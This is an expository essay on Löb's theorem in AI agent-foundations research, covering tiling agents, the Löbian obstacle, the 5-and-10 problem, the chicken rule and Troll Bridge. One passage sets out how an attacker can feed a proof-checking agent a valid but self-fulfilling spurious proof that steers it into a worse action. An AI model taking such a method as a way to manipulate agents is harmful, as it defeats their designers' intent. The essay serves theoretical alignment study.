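For any fixed limit on complexity, PA has a truth formula for the sentences within that limit, but it has none that covers all sentences. Complexity here is roughly the number of times "for every" and "there is" alternate in a sentence. Some limit covers C and all the axioms in F. A proof of C from F may use formulas above that limit, but a theorem Gerhard Gentzen published in the 1930s lets us rewrite any such proof without them. PA can carry out this rewriting and then prove by induction that every line of the new proof is true.

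If C is 0 = 1, this means that PA proves F consistent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that the set theory ZFC likewise proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. No finite set of axioms could replace PA's infinite list, because if F proved everything that PA proves, F would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent.

By the second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Yet PA proves that any given finite set of its axioms is consistent, and a proof of a contradiction in PA would be finite, so it would use only finitely many axioms. These facts seem to give a proof within PA that the whole of PA is consistent, so if PA is consistent, that argument must fail somewhere.

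Let Fₙ be the first n axioms of PA. PA proves "F₁ is consistent", "F₂ is consistent" and so on, but each has its own proof, and the proofs use truth formulas for more and more complex sentences. The consistency of PA is the single claim "for every n, Fₙ is consistent", and proving it would have to cover every n in a single finite proof.

PA comes very close to having one. The recipe for writing the nth proof is mechanical, and PA can show that the recipe always works. So PA proves:

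For every n, PA proves that Fₙ is consistent.

To finish, we would only have to remove the words "PA proves that". But that step is a reflection principle for PA, and PA doesn't have it. (PA can also vouch for all proofs up to a fixed length, which is a different kind of limit with its own complications.)

### A consistent theory that nobody should trust

A reasoner should not accept a theory's proofs just because it can show that the theory is consistent, since a consistent theory can still prove false statements. An example is PA*, which is PA with the added axiom □(0 = 1), stating that PA is inconsistent. PA proves that G is equivalent to the consistency of PA, so PA* is the same theory as PA plus ¬G, the earlier example of a theory that is consistent (if PA is) but not sound. PA* even proves its own inconsistency, since any proof in PA is also a proof in PA*.

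Suppose a machine prints the theorems of PA one after another and stops if it ever prints 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the machine runs forever, but PA* proves that it stops. An agent that reasons in PA* and must eventually open a valve could decide to wait until the machine stops. It would never open the valve or derive a contradiction that might reveal the mistake.

Consistency does guarantee that one kind of theorem is true. Suppose a consistent theory that includes PA proves "no number has property P", where a machine can check whether a given number has P. If some number did have P, the theory could prove this by calculation and would contradict itself. So no number has P. The same argument applies to PA*, so its theorems that something never happens are true, at least when a machine could have confirmed the event. But consistency does not guarantee the truth of its theorem that the machine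 will stop.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that acts only on proofs runs into Löb's theorem when it tries to build another agent like itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, was released as a draft in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and its abstract appears in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013). The paper models self-modification with "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, as a tile repeats across a floor.

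Suppose the parent agent uses a theory T and the child uses a theory T′. Call an action safe if it achieves the goal both agents share. The child takes an action only if it finds a proof in T′ that the action is safe. Before building the child, the parent wants to prove in T that the child will take only safe actions.

The parent could try to predict every action and check each one. But if it could do that, it would have little reason to build the child. The 2013 paper therefore adopts what it calls the Vingean principle, which Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, restate as a condition on any result about tiling: it must allow for a child whose choices the parent can't predict. The parent has to rely on a general argument. It can read the child's program and prove that the child acts only on proofs in T′. What it still needs is:

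For every action b, if T′ proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

If T′ is the same theory as T, these are reflection statements for T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove them for every action only if it proves that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. A sound theory can't prove that, so the parent can't approve the child, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

The parent would be worse off if it could approve the child. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester. The suggester proposes another action, with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof fails. The agent doesn't have to trust the suggester,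 because a bad suggestion won't come with a valid proof. But if the agent's theory proved its own reflection statements for claims of this kind, it would prove that the default was the worst of all possible policies, and any suggestion would pass the check.

This design is close to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. A reader of the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire's 2015 survey, *An introduction to Löb's theorem in MIRI research*, asked whether Gödel machines meet the obstacle too, and another replied that they do. LaVictoire wrote the survey to explain why so many MIRI papers cite Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955. His short answer, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes, is that the theorem shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the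 universe.

### Three handovers and then no more

The ladder lets the parent avoid the obstacle, at least for a while. Suppose the goal is to keep a dam from ever overflowing. Agent A controls the gates and reasons in T₃. It considers handing control to agent B, which keeps the gates at a default setting, already proved safe, unless it finds a proof in T₂ that some other action is safe.

A reads B's program and proves that B departs from the default only when T₂ proves that B's action is safe. For each action b, T₃ has the axiom "if T₂ proves that b is safe, then b is safe". So A proves that whatever B does is safe, without knowing what B will do. Building a successor is also an action, so A's argument covers it if B builds one.

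| Agent | Reasons in | Wants to hand over to an agent that uses | Can it prove the handover safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | T₃ | T₂ | Yes, from the axioms of T₃ about T₂ |
| B | T₂ | T₁ | Yes, from the axioms of T₂ about T₁ |
| C | T₁ | PA | Yes, from the axioms of T₁ about PA |
| D | PA | PA | No, by Löb's theorem |

D can still operate the gates whenever it proves a particular action safe, but it can't prove in general that a successor using PA will do the same. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, even leaving its own program unchanged counts as choosing a successor, so D can't use such a proof to justify continuing as it is.

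D's one remaining option is to hand over to an agent that uses only a finite set F of PA's axioms. This works because PA can prove that any finite set of its own axioms is reliable. PA's proof that F is reliable about the dam also uses only finitely many axioms, so an agent with a larger finite set could have made the same handover. We can make the chain of handovers as long as we like, but we have to fix its length when we choose the first finite set, since each later set must be weaker.

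Fallenstein and Soares build the ladder on ZFC instead of PA. An agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches ZFC and has to stop. They call this unsatisfactory but think it may lead to something better. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated public reviews* describes a prototype of a similar ladder for HOL, a logic that several computer proof assistants use. The prototype automatically proves statements of this form: if a formula has a proof that assumes n inaccessible cardinals (a kind of extremely large infinite set), then the formula is true, provided that n + 1 of them exist.

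### The button that nobody presses

Löb's theorem imposes bounded trust as a restriction, but Fallenstein and Soares argue that what they call the procrastination paradox is also a reason to want it.

An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next moment. It reasons that if it waits now, then at the next moment it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it now. The agent reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button.

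The agent counts its own future proof as a reason to believe that the button will get pressed, but that proof will depend in the same way on a later one. An agent that uses ZFC without assuming that ZFC is sound can't rely on a future proof like this, so it fails to justify waiting and presses the button. On one view, the Löbian obstacle is what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

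The delay ends on the ladder. An agent with T₃ can leave pressing the button to a successor with T₂, which can leave it to one with T₁. An agent that has reached PA can't justify leaving it to another agent with PA, so it presses the button if pressing is its default.

### Chains that never run out

One construction in the 2013 paper, nicknamed the waterfall, allows a chain with no last agent. It uses an infinite sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …, all extending PA, in which each theory proves that the next is sound. An agent that uses U₀ can therefore approve one that uses U₁, which can approve one that uses U₂, and so on. The definition looks circular because each theory's axioms refer to the next theory. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies it.

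Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories in the waterfall are consistent but unsound. A better choice of theories wouldn't help, because in any infinite sequence where each theory proves the next one sound, only nonstandard structures, and not the ordinary numbers, satisfy the theories' axioms. A workshop note by Yudkowsky presents this theorem, which is due to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong.

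Yudkowsky calls this result the Procrastination Theorem, and the button shows why it holds. Agent n uses the theory Uₙ and has one chance to press the button. It presses unless Uₙ proves that some later agent will. Uₙ proves that either agent n + 1 presses or Uₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent will. Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is sound, so in the second case a later agent does press. Uₙ therefore proves that some agent after n presses, and agent n doesn't press. The same argument applies to every n, so no agent ever presses, and every theory in the sequence has proved something false.

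Another construction, parametric polymorphism, keeps the same theory throughout. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified number, and in its simplest form the new axioms state that if κ is above 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. Suppose the goal is that the dam doesn't overflow in the next κ steps. The parent checks one step itself and hands over to a child that has proved the same claim about the κ steps after the handover. The axiom guarantees κ − 1 of those steps, which is all the parent still needs. According to a comment under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent can always approve a similar successor and never finds out how large κ is. However, its guarantee covers only κ steps, and it can't prove that κ is even as large as 10.

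Fallenstein avoids the unsoundness by asking for less. In this sequence each theory proves only that the next is consistent:

Uₙ is PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent".

For any particular n, PA can decide whether n codes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, no n does, so each Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA can't prove this for all n at once, which keeps the theories in the sequence from being inconsistent.

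To see that U₀ is consistent, suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some n is the smallest code of a contradiction. PA can prove this, so the extra axiom of Uₙ has no effect and Uₙ is equivalent to PA. The theory before it is PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on back to U₀, giving a finite sequence of theories that ZFC proves consistent. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, U₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if U₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. So if U₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that, then prove its own consistency, and so be inconsistent. The rest of the sequence is then consistent too, and since the added axioms are all true, every theory in it is sound.

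If a theory is consistent, we can trust its proofs that something never happens. An agent can therefore use the sequence of theories indefinitely for a goal like "do not destroy the world", as long as a computer could confirm the destruction at some definite time if it happened. Each theory is still weaker than the one before, but by a standard measure of mathematical strength the decline stops after finitely many steps.

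Fallenstein and Soares extend this to their agent with a suggester, which leaves its default only for an action it can prove is at least as good. If later rewards count for less, and the total possible reward is finite and computable, then "this action does at least as well as the default" becomes a claim about every finite stretch of time, which a machine can check stretch by stretch. Their result still requires the agent to prove some basic facts about its environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that one class of causal models meets this condition. The approach still can't handle a goal like "press the button at some point, no matter when".

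### Handing over to an equal

These limits still prevent an agent from fully trusting another that reasons exactly as it does, which seems too cautious. Mathematicians accept each other's results without checking that their colleagues use weaker axioms than their own. An agent whose program doesn't change overnight will be just as reliable in the morning.

Under this policy, an agent can still accept a conclusion from an equally strong agent that shows its proof, because checking the proof requires no reflection statement. It can't accept the conclusion just because it learns that the other agent has a proof. Someone therefore has to stay and check the proofs, which defeats the purpose if the successor is supposed to take over.

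In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver suggests, as a compromise, letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to decide whether to act on the second agent's conclusions, which Weaver addresses with a separate notion of assertibility. For a machine that modifies itself, the compromise could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Weaver doesn't claim that this settles the harder case, where the second agent acts on its own.

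An agent might also try to assert its own soundness without knowing exactly which program it is. *Self-referential theories* (2020) proves that, given some mild further axioms, a theory is untrue if it asserts its own truth and identifies the program that generates its theorems. The paper describes families of true theories that only just avoid this combination. But an agent that rewrites its own code has to be able to read it, so it would be hard for the agent to keep from knowing which program it is.

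The remaining objection is that people trust their own reasoning, apparently from outside any one formal theory. Whether an artificial reasoner could do the same is a separate question from what its theory can prove.

### Replacing proof with expected utility

The abstract of the 2013 paper states that its methods only partially address the underlying puzzles and that its extension to probability is very crude. According to the wiki page *Löb's theorem*, the obstacle was a major focus at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016. It became much less important there after the invention of the Garrabrant inductor, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted.

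Demski and colleagues return to tiling in 2025 without requiring proofs. They start from Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In their sense, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the chance.

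Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, and it assumes that the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how its program works. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and has no later decision to trust. They also prove a version for an agent that decides case by case, but this agent trusts itself only because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They go on to look for more realistic assumptions, and they describe all the results as sketches.

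These theorems don't remove the obstacle for agents that need proof. An agent that doesn't want to change its successor may still be unable to prove that the successor's conclusions are true. Using probability doesn't guarantee that a system avoids the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, designed to get around the obstacle, ran into the paradox in almost the same form.

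The 2025 work also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. An undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken this requirement by allowing an error in one of the assumptions, as long as the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

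## The case for committing in advance to defy proofs about one's own actions

An agent that trusts only weaker theories can still have problems with proofs about its own behaviour. A reflection statement such as "if it is provable that I will open the valve, then I will open it" can follow from the agent's own program, even if the agent trusts no theory.

Suppose an agent controls a valve, and its program starts with this rule:

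If PA proves that this program opens the valve, open the valve.

If PA has no such proof, the program then weighs the reasons for and against. The program can refer to itself by the method used in the diagonal lemma. A search for a proof might never end, so we let the agent consult an oracle, an imaginary device that always reports correctly whether PA proves a given sentence.

Let X be the sentence "the agent opens the valve". By the design of the program, if PA proves X, then X is true, because the agent will obey the proof. PA can describe the program and derive this implication, so PA proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. The oracle reports this, and the agent opens the valve without weighing its options.

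The argument doesn't depend on any facts about the valve. If the rule were about keeping the valve shut, the agent would keep it shut. If the program contained both rules, the agent would follow whichever came first, and PA, if consistent, couldn't then prove that the agent does the opposite. Casper's *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this as one of two "Löbian pitfalls". An agent that obeys proofs about its own actions can be led to do anything, while one willing to defy them faces a different problem, described below.

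Some of Casper's readers objected that the argument assumes the agent's theory is sound. A theory that proved □C → C for every C would already be inconsistent. Casper replied that the agent doesn't have to prove its own consistency and only has to be willing to obey. This reply is correct for the valve. The argument needs □X → X for only one sentence, and PA proves that implication by analysing a program. The agent can make X true by opening the valve, but no action of its could make "1 + 2 = 5" true.

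### The choice between $5 and $10

An agent that only compares payoffs can end up acting much like a program that obeys predictions about itself, which few people would write. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with an agent that wants as much money as possible and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

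Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount it ends up with. The world is as simple as possible: U always equals A. The agent follows this program:

The agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes $5. Otherwise, it takes $10.

This seems reasonable, since the agent takes $5 only if it has a proof that $5 is better. Now let P be the sentence

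(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

The second half looks false, because anyone who takes $10 has $10. But PA proves P, by the following argument.

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. P has the form that the program looks for, with x = 5 and y = 0. So the agent takes $5.
3. Since A = 5 and U = A, the first half of P is true.
4. Since the agent doesn't take $10, "A = 10" is false. A conditional with a false first half is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
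5. Therefore, if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent takes $5 because it finds a proof of P in PA. The second half of P is true only because the agent never takes $10, which also makes "if A = 10 then U = 1,000,000" true. *Embedded Agency* calls such a proof spurious. More thinking won't correct the agent's mistake, because the proof is valid.

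The agent needed to know what would have happened if it had taken $10. Philosophers call such a claim a counterfactual. The arrow in PA means only that the first half isn't true while the second is false, so it doesn't help the agent judge an action it doesn't take.

The agent could avoid the problem here by asking what any program that takes $10 would receive. In *UDT with Known Search Order* (UDT stands for updateless decision theory), Benson-Tilsen (2014) grants that this works when the payoff depends only on the action. But he wants to understand agents that can deduce which programs are copies of themselves and take into account that those copies will act as they do. Such an agent has to reason about what follows from its own program taking a given action.

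### How the order of the search matters

The program above favours $5, as *Embedded Agency* admits. The agent takes $5 only if it finds a proof that $5 is better, and otherwise takes $10 by default. If we swap the two bills in the program, the agent takes $10.

Benson-Tilsen studies a program that treats the actions more evenly. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff, and records the first payoff for which PA does. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. For example, the agent might check a payoff of 5 first for the $5 bill and a payoff of 0 first for the $10 bill.

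If PA proves that the agent takes $5, then PA proves that it doesn't take $10, and so proves "if A = 10 then U = 0". The agent checks 0 first, so it records 0 for the $10 bill. It records 5 for the $5 bill and takes $5. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that the agent takes $5, then the agent takes $5". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes $5.

If the agent had checked the value 10 first for the $10 bill, it would have recorded 10 and taken that bill. So the result depends on the search order and on whether PA can prove what the agent will find first. Benson-Tilsen notes that this argument can't work for every order, since PA could then prove in the same way that the agent takes $10, and would be inconsistent.

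*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that people confuse PA proving P with the agent's search finding a proof of P. Only what the search finds affects what the agent does. If the program guarantees that any proof of P leads to $5, then on this view we have built an agent that was never going to get more than $5, and its behaviour isn't so strange. The distinction is important, but it doesn't make the problem harmless, because a designer may choose a search order for reasons unrelated to the payoffs.

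For example, an agent that tries short proofs first takes $10 in the simple world, because the honest proof there is very short. But if the world's program runs a long calculation before paying out the same amounts, an honest proof has to follow that calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it. *Embedded Agency* concludes that the shortest proof will then be spurious.

Someone could also supply a spurious proof on purpose. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10. The agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and obeys it if it is a valid proof that some action is best. An attacker wants to prove this sentence:

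If the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 5, and if it doesn't, the payoff is at most 5.

The sentence has to describe how the agent responds to the proof it receives, but a proof can't contain a full copy of itself. The attacker therefore writes a program that searches for a proof of the sentence and sends the agent whatever it finds, and the sentence refers to the proof as this program's output. If the sentence has a proof, the program finds it, the agent takes action 1, and the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence does have a proof, so the agent gets only 5.

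The agent makes the claim true by acting on it, so checking the proof was no protection. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* concludes that valid mathematical arguments can lead such an agent to take any action. It also describes how an agent could make the right choice by luck. If action 2 actually yielded 0 after a long calculation, the agent might still choose action 1 because of a spurious proof, and we couldn't tell from its choice that anything was wrong.

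Uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case. An agent might also be almost certain that it will go left, believing it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then expect going right to be terrible, since a damaged agent would do many other harmful things. If it goes left only for this reason, it has never considered what is on the right.

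### The chicken rule

PA proves the true conditional "if A = 10 then U = 10". If it also proves "if A = 10 then U = 0", it proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, because U can't be both 10 and 0. A spurious proof about an action therefore comes with a proof that the agent won't take that action. If PA has no proof that the agent won't take an action, it has no spurious proofs about that action.

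Benson-Tilsen credits Vladimir Nesov with a rule that achieves this, which Vladimir Slepnev reported in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011):

Before doing anything else, look for a proof that you will not take some action. If there is one, take that action.

This is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". There could be several such proofs, so we let the oracle return the first one in some fixed order. If PA is consistent, there are none:

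1. Suppose PA proves of some action that the agent won't take it. Let p be the first such proof, and let a be the action.
2. By the chicken rule, the agent takes a.
3. PA can prove this by calculation. It checks p, checks the finitely many texts that come before p, and applies the rule. So PA proves that the agent takes a.
4. But p is a proof that the agent doesn't take a. So PA is inconsistent.

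Benson-Tilsen assumes that PA is sound, which also covers a version where the agent asks about its actions one at a time. In that version, PA would have to prove that the agent got the answer "no" for the earlier actions, and PA often can't prove that something has no proof. Consistency is then enough for the first action, but the later ones need 1-consistency.

After finding no proof that it will avoid either bill, the agent compares payoffs as before. PA can prove only the true payoffs, $5 for the $5 bill and $10 for the $10 bill, so the agent takes the $10 bill.

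The argument for P now fails at step 2. If PA proved P, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take $10, and the chicken rule would apply before the agent compared any payoffs. We can no longer conclude that it takes $5, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

If PA is consistent, the agent never has to carry out its commitment, so it never does the seemingly irrational thing of acting just because of a proof that it won't. Defying such a proof would show that PA is inconsistent, so a consistent PA has no such proof. Casper therefore calls the contradictions only hypothetical. If PA is inconsistent, the agent may have to act on its commitment, but PA then proves every sentence, and any choice based on its proofs is worth little.

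The agent loses some knowledge of itself. It takes $10, but PA can't prove this, since a proof that the agent takes $10 would also show that it doesn't take $5. The next theory on the ladder, T₁, can prove it, because T₁ proves that PA is consistent. Benson-Tilsen dislikes the rule because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. He also doubts whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule, and he expects it to be harder to apply to agents that use probabilities.

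Nevertheless, Benson-Tilsen proves that something like the chicken rule is unavoidable for his agents. Suppose we know which actions and payoffs are possible, but not which action leads to which payoff. The only search order that guarantees the best result starts, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. If PA then proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to this highest payoff, so the agent would be drawn to the action PA had ruled out, much as under the chicken rule. He takes the result as slight evidence that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to give up some self-knowledge.

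### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule makes an agent act for a bad reason if its theory is inconsistent. In Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem, the remote possibility of inconsistency determines what the agent does even if its theory is consistent. Abram Demski described the problem in *Troll Bridge* (2019).

An agent wants to cross a river. It can wade, which is unpleasant, or use a bridge. A troll under the bridge will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason". In the logical version, this means the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it and PA is inconsistent.

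| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent wades | 0 |
| The agent crosses and PA is consistent | +10 |
| The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | −10 |

If PA is consistent, the bridge is safe. The agent first applies the chicken rule. If that doesn't settle the matter, it crosses if PA proves that crossing leads to +10, and otherwise it wades. (This is slightly simpler than Demski's agent, which looks for proofs about every payoff.)

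Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA proves D as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves D.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It must have found either a proof that it won't cross, or a proof that crossing leads to +10.
3. A proof that crossing leads to +10, together with D, would give a proof that the agent won't cross. The chicken rule would then have applied first. So the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
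4. PA can check this by calculation, so it proves that the agent crosses. But the chicken rule applied because PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. So PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. Dropping the supposition in step 2, we have shown that if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10. That is D.
7. Dropping the supposition in step 1, we have shown □D → D. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

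If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing leads to +10, since it would then prove that the agent won't cross. So the agent wades and gets 0.

The proof in *Troll Bridge* applies Löb's theorem earlier, while still supposing that the agent crosses. A reader objected that this isn't generally valid. The theorem requires PA to prove the reflection statement outright, as the faulty proof that 2 = 1 showed. The proof above drops the supposition about crossing before applying the theorem, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

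The agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong to Demski. It reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by stepping onto the bridge. He doesn't blame the agent for wading, because the bridge's safety depends on the consistency of the agent's theory. An agent that acts only on proofs can't be expected to cross when it can't prove that its theory is consistent.

The reader who objected to this use of Löb's theorem had first said that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default instead of wading. Demski replied that we can change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. He hadn't checked every detail of the new proof, but he thought it would already be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on which default its designer happened to choose.

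### Refusing to risk a millionth

The next version is about an agent that can take risks. It assigns probabilities to sentences, giving probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. It judges each action by the expected payoff conditional on taking it. Calculating this requires dividing by the action's probability, so the expected payoff is undefined if that probability is 0. The agent therefore needs its own chicken rule. It crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, and wades if its probability of wading is 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and wades if there is a tie.

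The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing was 0. The argument is shorter than before:

1. Suppose PA proves D, that if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10. Then the agent is certain of D.
2. Suppose the agent crosses. It can't have done so because crossing had the higher expected payoff, since it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. So its probability of crossing must have been 0.
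3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
4. So if PA proves D, then D is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

The agent becomes certain of D and wades. The argument uses the number −10 only to show that crossing is worse than wading, so it works equally well if the explosion has a utility of −0.000001. A safe crossing is still worth 10. An agent that weighed these utilities in the ordinary way would cross unless it thought the chance of an explosion was above 99.99999%. Our agent refuses to cross no matter how low it initially puts the chance that its chicken rule would make it cross. Demski considers this an outright mistake, which makes the probabilistic version more serious than the logical one.

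Demski argues that crossing the bridge occasionally at random, to learn whether it is safe, closely resembles following the chicken rule. Under one version of the rule, the agent takes any action that has probability 0, and under a more general version, it takes any action whose probability is below some small threshold. An exploring agent takes every action a small fraction of the time. When it crosses at random, it isn't crossing because that is a good idea, so the troll for an exploring agent punishes random crossings too.

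Demski reports that even an agent using logical induction, the method of the Garrabrant inductor, eventually runs into the problem. It may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof of D and never cross again. He omits the proof of this claim. A simple learner that does no logical reasoning isn't affected in the same way. If it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses, gets its reward and keeps crossing.

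### Separating "if I do" from "if I did"

A natural reply is that the agent shouldn't treat a proved conditional as a counterfactual. If PA is consistent, D is true only because the agent never crosses, just as the second half of P is true only because it never takes $10. We can't learn from either sentence what would happen if the agent acted differently.

Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, suggests this reply. The example has no troll. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that this leads to 10. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA has such a proof, and PA can verify that proof, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. But the agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its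 own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent, and the payoff is 0. So PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0".

*A Counterexample* calls this reasoning causally backwards. The proof search causes the action, but the argument starts from the action and works back to what the search must have found. The argument is logically valid, but it doesn't show what the action would cause. In a causal network diagram, people cut the links between an event and its own causes before working out its effects. *A Counterexample* adds that nobody yet has a good equivalent for logic.

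The example also refutes Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that the length of proofs could identify the real counterfactuals. Roughly, the conjecture says that Y would happen if X did whenever "if X, then Y" has a short proof and "if X, then not Y" has only much longer proofs or none. Suppose the agent in the example searches only for proofs up to some maximum length. The proof that action 1 leads to 0 stays short even if this maximum is very large, while any proof that it leads to 10 must be longer than the maximum, so the conjecture wrongly implies that action 1 would lead to 0.

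Casper follows Demski in distinguishing two kinds of theory about counterfactuals. On an inferential theory, an agent that has proved "if I cross, the bridge blows up" must also expect the bridge to blow up if it were to cross. On a subjective theory, its expectation can differ from what it has proved. A subjective theory blocks the argument for D at the step that infers why the agent crossed. Even if PA proved D, the agent might expect crossing to go well and cross for that reason, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. So we can't derive □D → D and then use Löb's theorem to prove D. Casper adds that the agent's expectations and proofs therefore never disagree here. Like the chicken rule, the solution relies on a willingness to defy proofs that the agent never has to act on.

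In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski suggests that agents could learn these expectations from experience. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely would expect to cross this one safely too. A commenter objected that such an agent would be ignoring conclusive evidence, and that the troll might count this as a dumb reason to cross. Demski accepted that solving the problem requires an agent willing to hold an expectation that conflicts with a proved conditional. He replied that a troll that punishes every such agent is assuming that proved conditionals are the right guide to action.

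The reply doesn't explain when an agent should set a proved conditional aside. If the agent can prove from the plans of an ordinary bridge that the bridge will collapse, it should stay off, however many similar bridges it has crossed. It needs a way to tell this proof from a spurious one. The same difficulty arose with the $10 bill. Experience also doesn't help when the agent faces a new kind of choice.

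### Whether the agent is right to stay off

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. An agent that acts only on proofs will cross only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea, and so that its theory is consistent. But only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, so the agent concludes that if it crosses, the bridge will blow up.

Their best evidence is that an onlooker should reason this way. Anyone who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. One commenter replied that this reasoning is right for the onlooker but wrong for the agent, because the onlooker is explaining something that has happened, while the agent is still deciding and should consider only what its decision would cause.

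Demski gives an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player believes that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest. The player therefore expects to fail and decides against the winning move. The mistake is to treat the move as a sign of poor play before working out what it achieves.

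An exchange with one reader led Demski to narrow this objection. He allows that if there is independent reason to think a move is foolish, it may make sense to expect more foolish moves after it. He rejects the circular argument that a move is foolish only because bad moves would follow, and that bad moves would follow only because it is foolish. He could imagine deciding that the agent that acts only on proofs is reasoning sensibly, since it never takes chances and has no proof that crossing is safe. That reason for not crossing doesn't depend on the circular argument.

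A reader posed another case to the commenter who wanted the agent to consider only what its decision would cause. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly when there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe and it should cross. The commenter replied that the agent can prove this bridge safe without mentioning its own actions. Like Henkin's sentence, "the bridge is safe" is equivalent to its own provability, so it follows directly from Löb's theorem.

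The agent is harder to defend in the probabilistic version. There it is designed to take risks, so the lack of a proof that the bridge is safe is no reason for it to stay off. Its defenders would have to explain why it should be certain of disaster, and why it should give up a likely gain of 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001.

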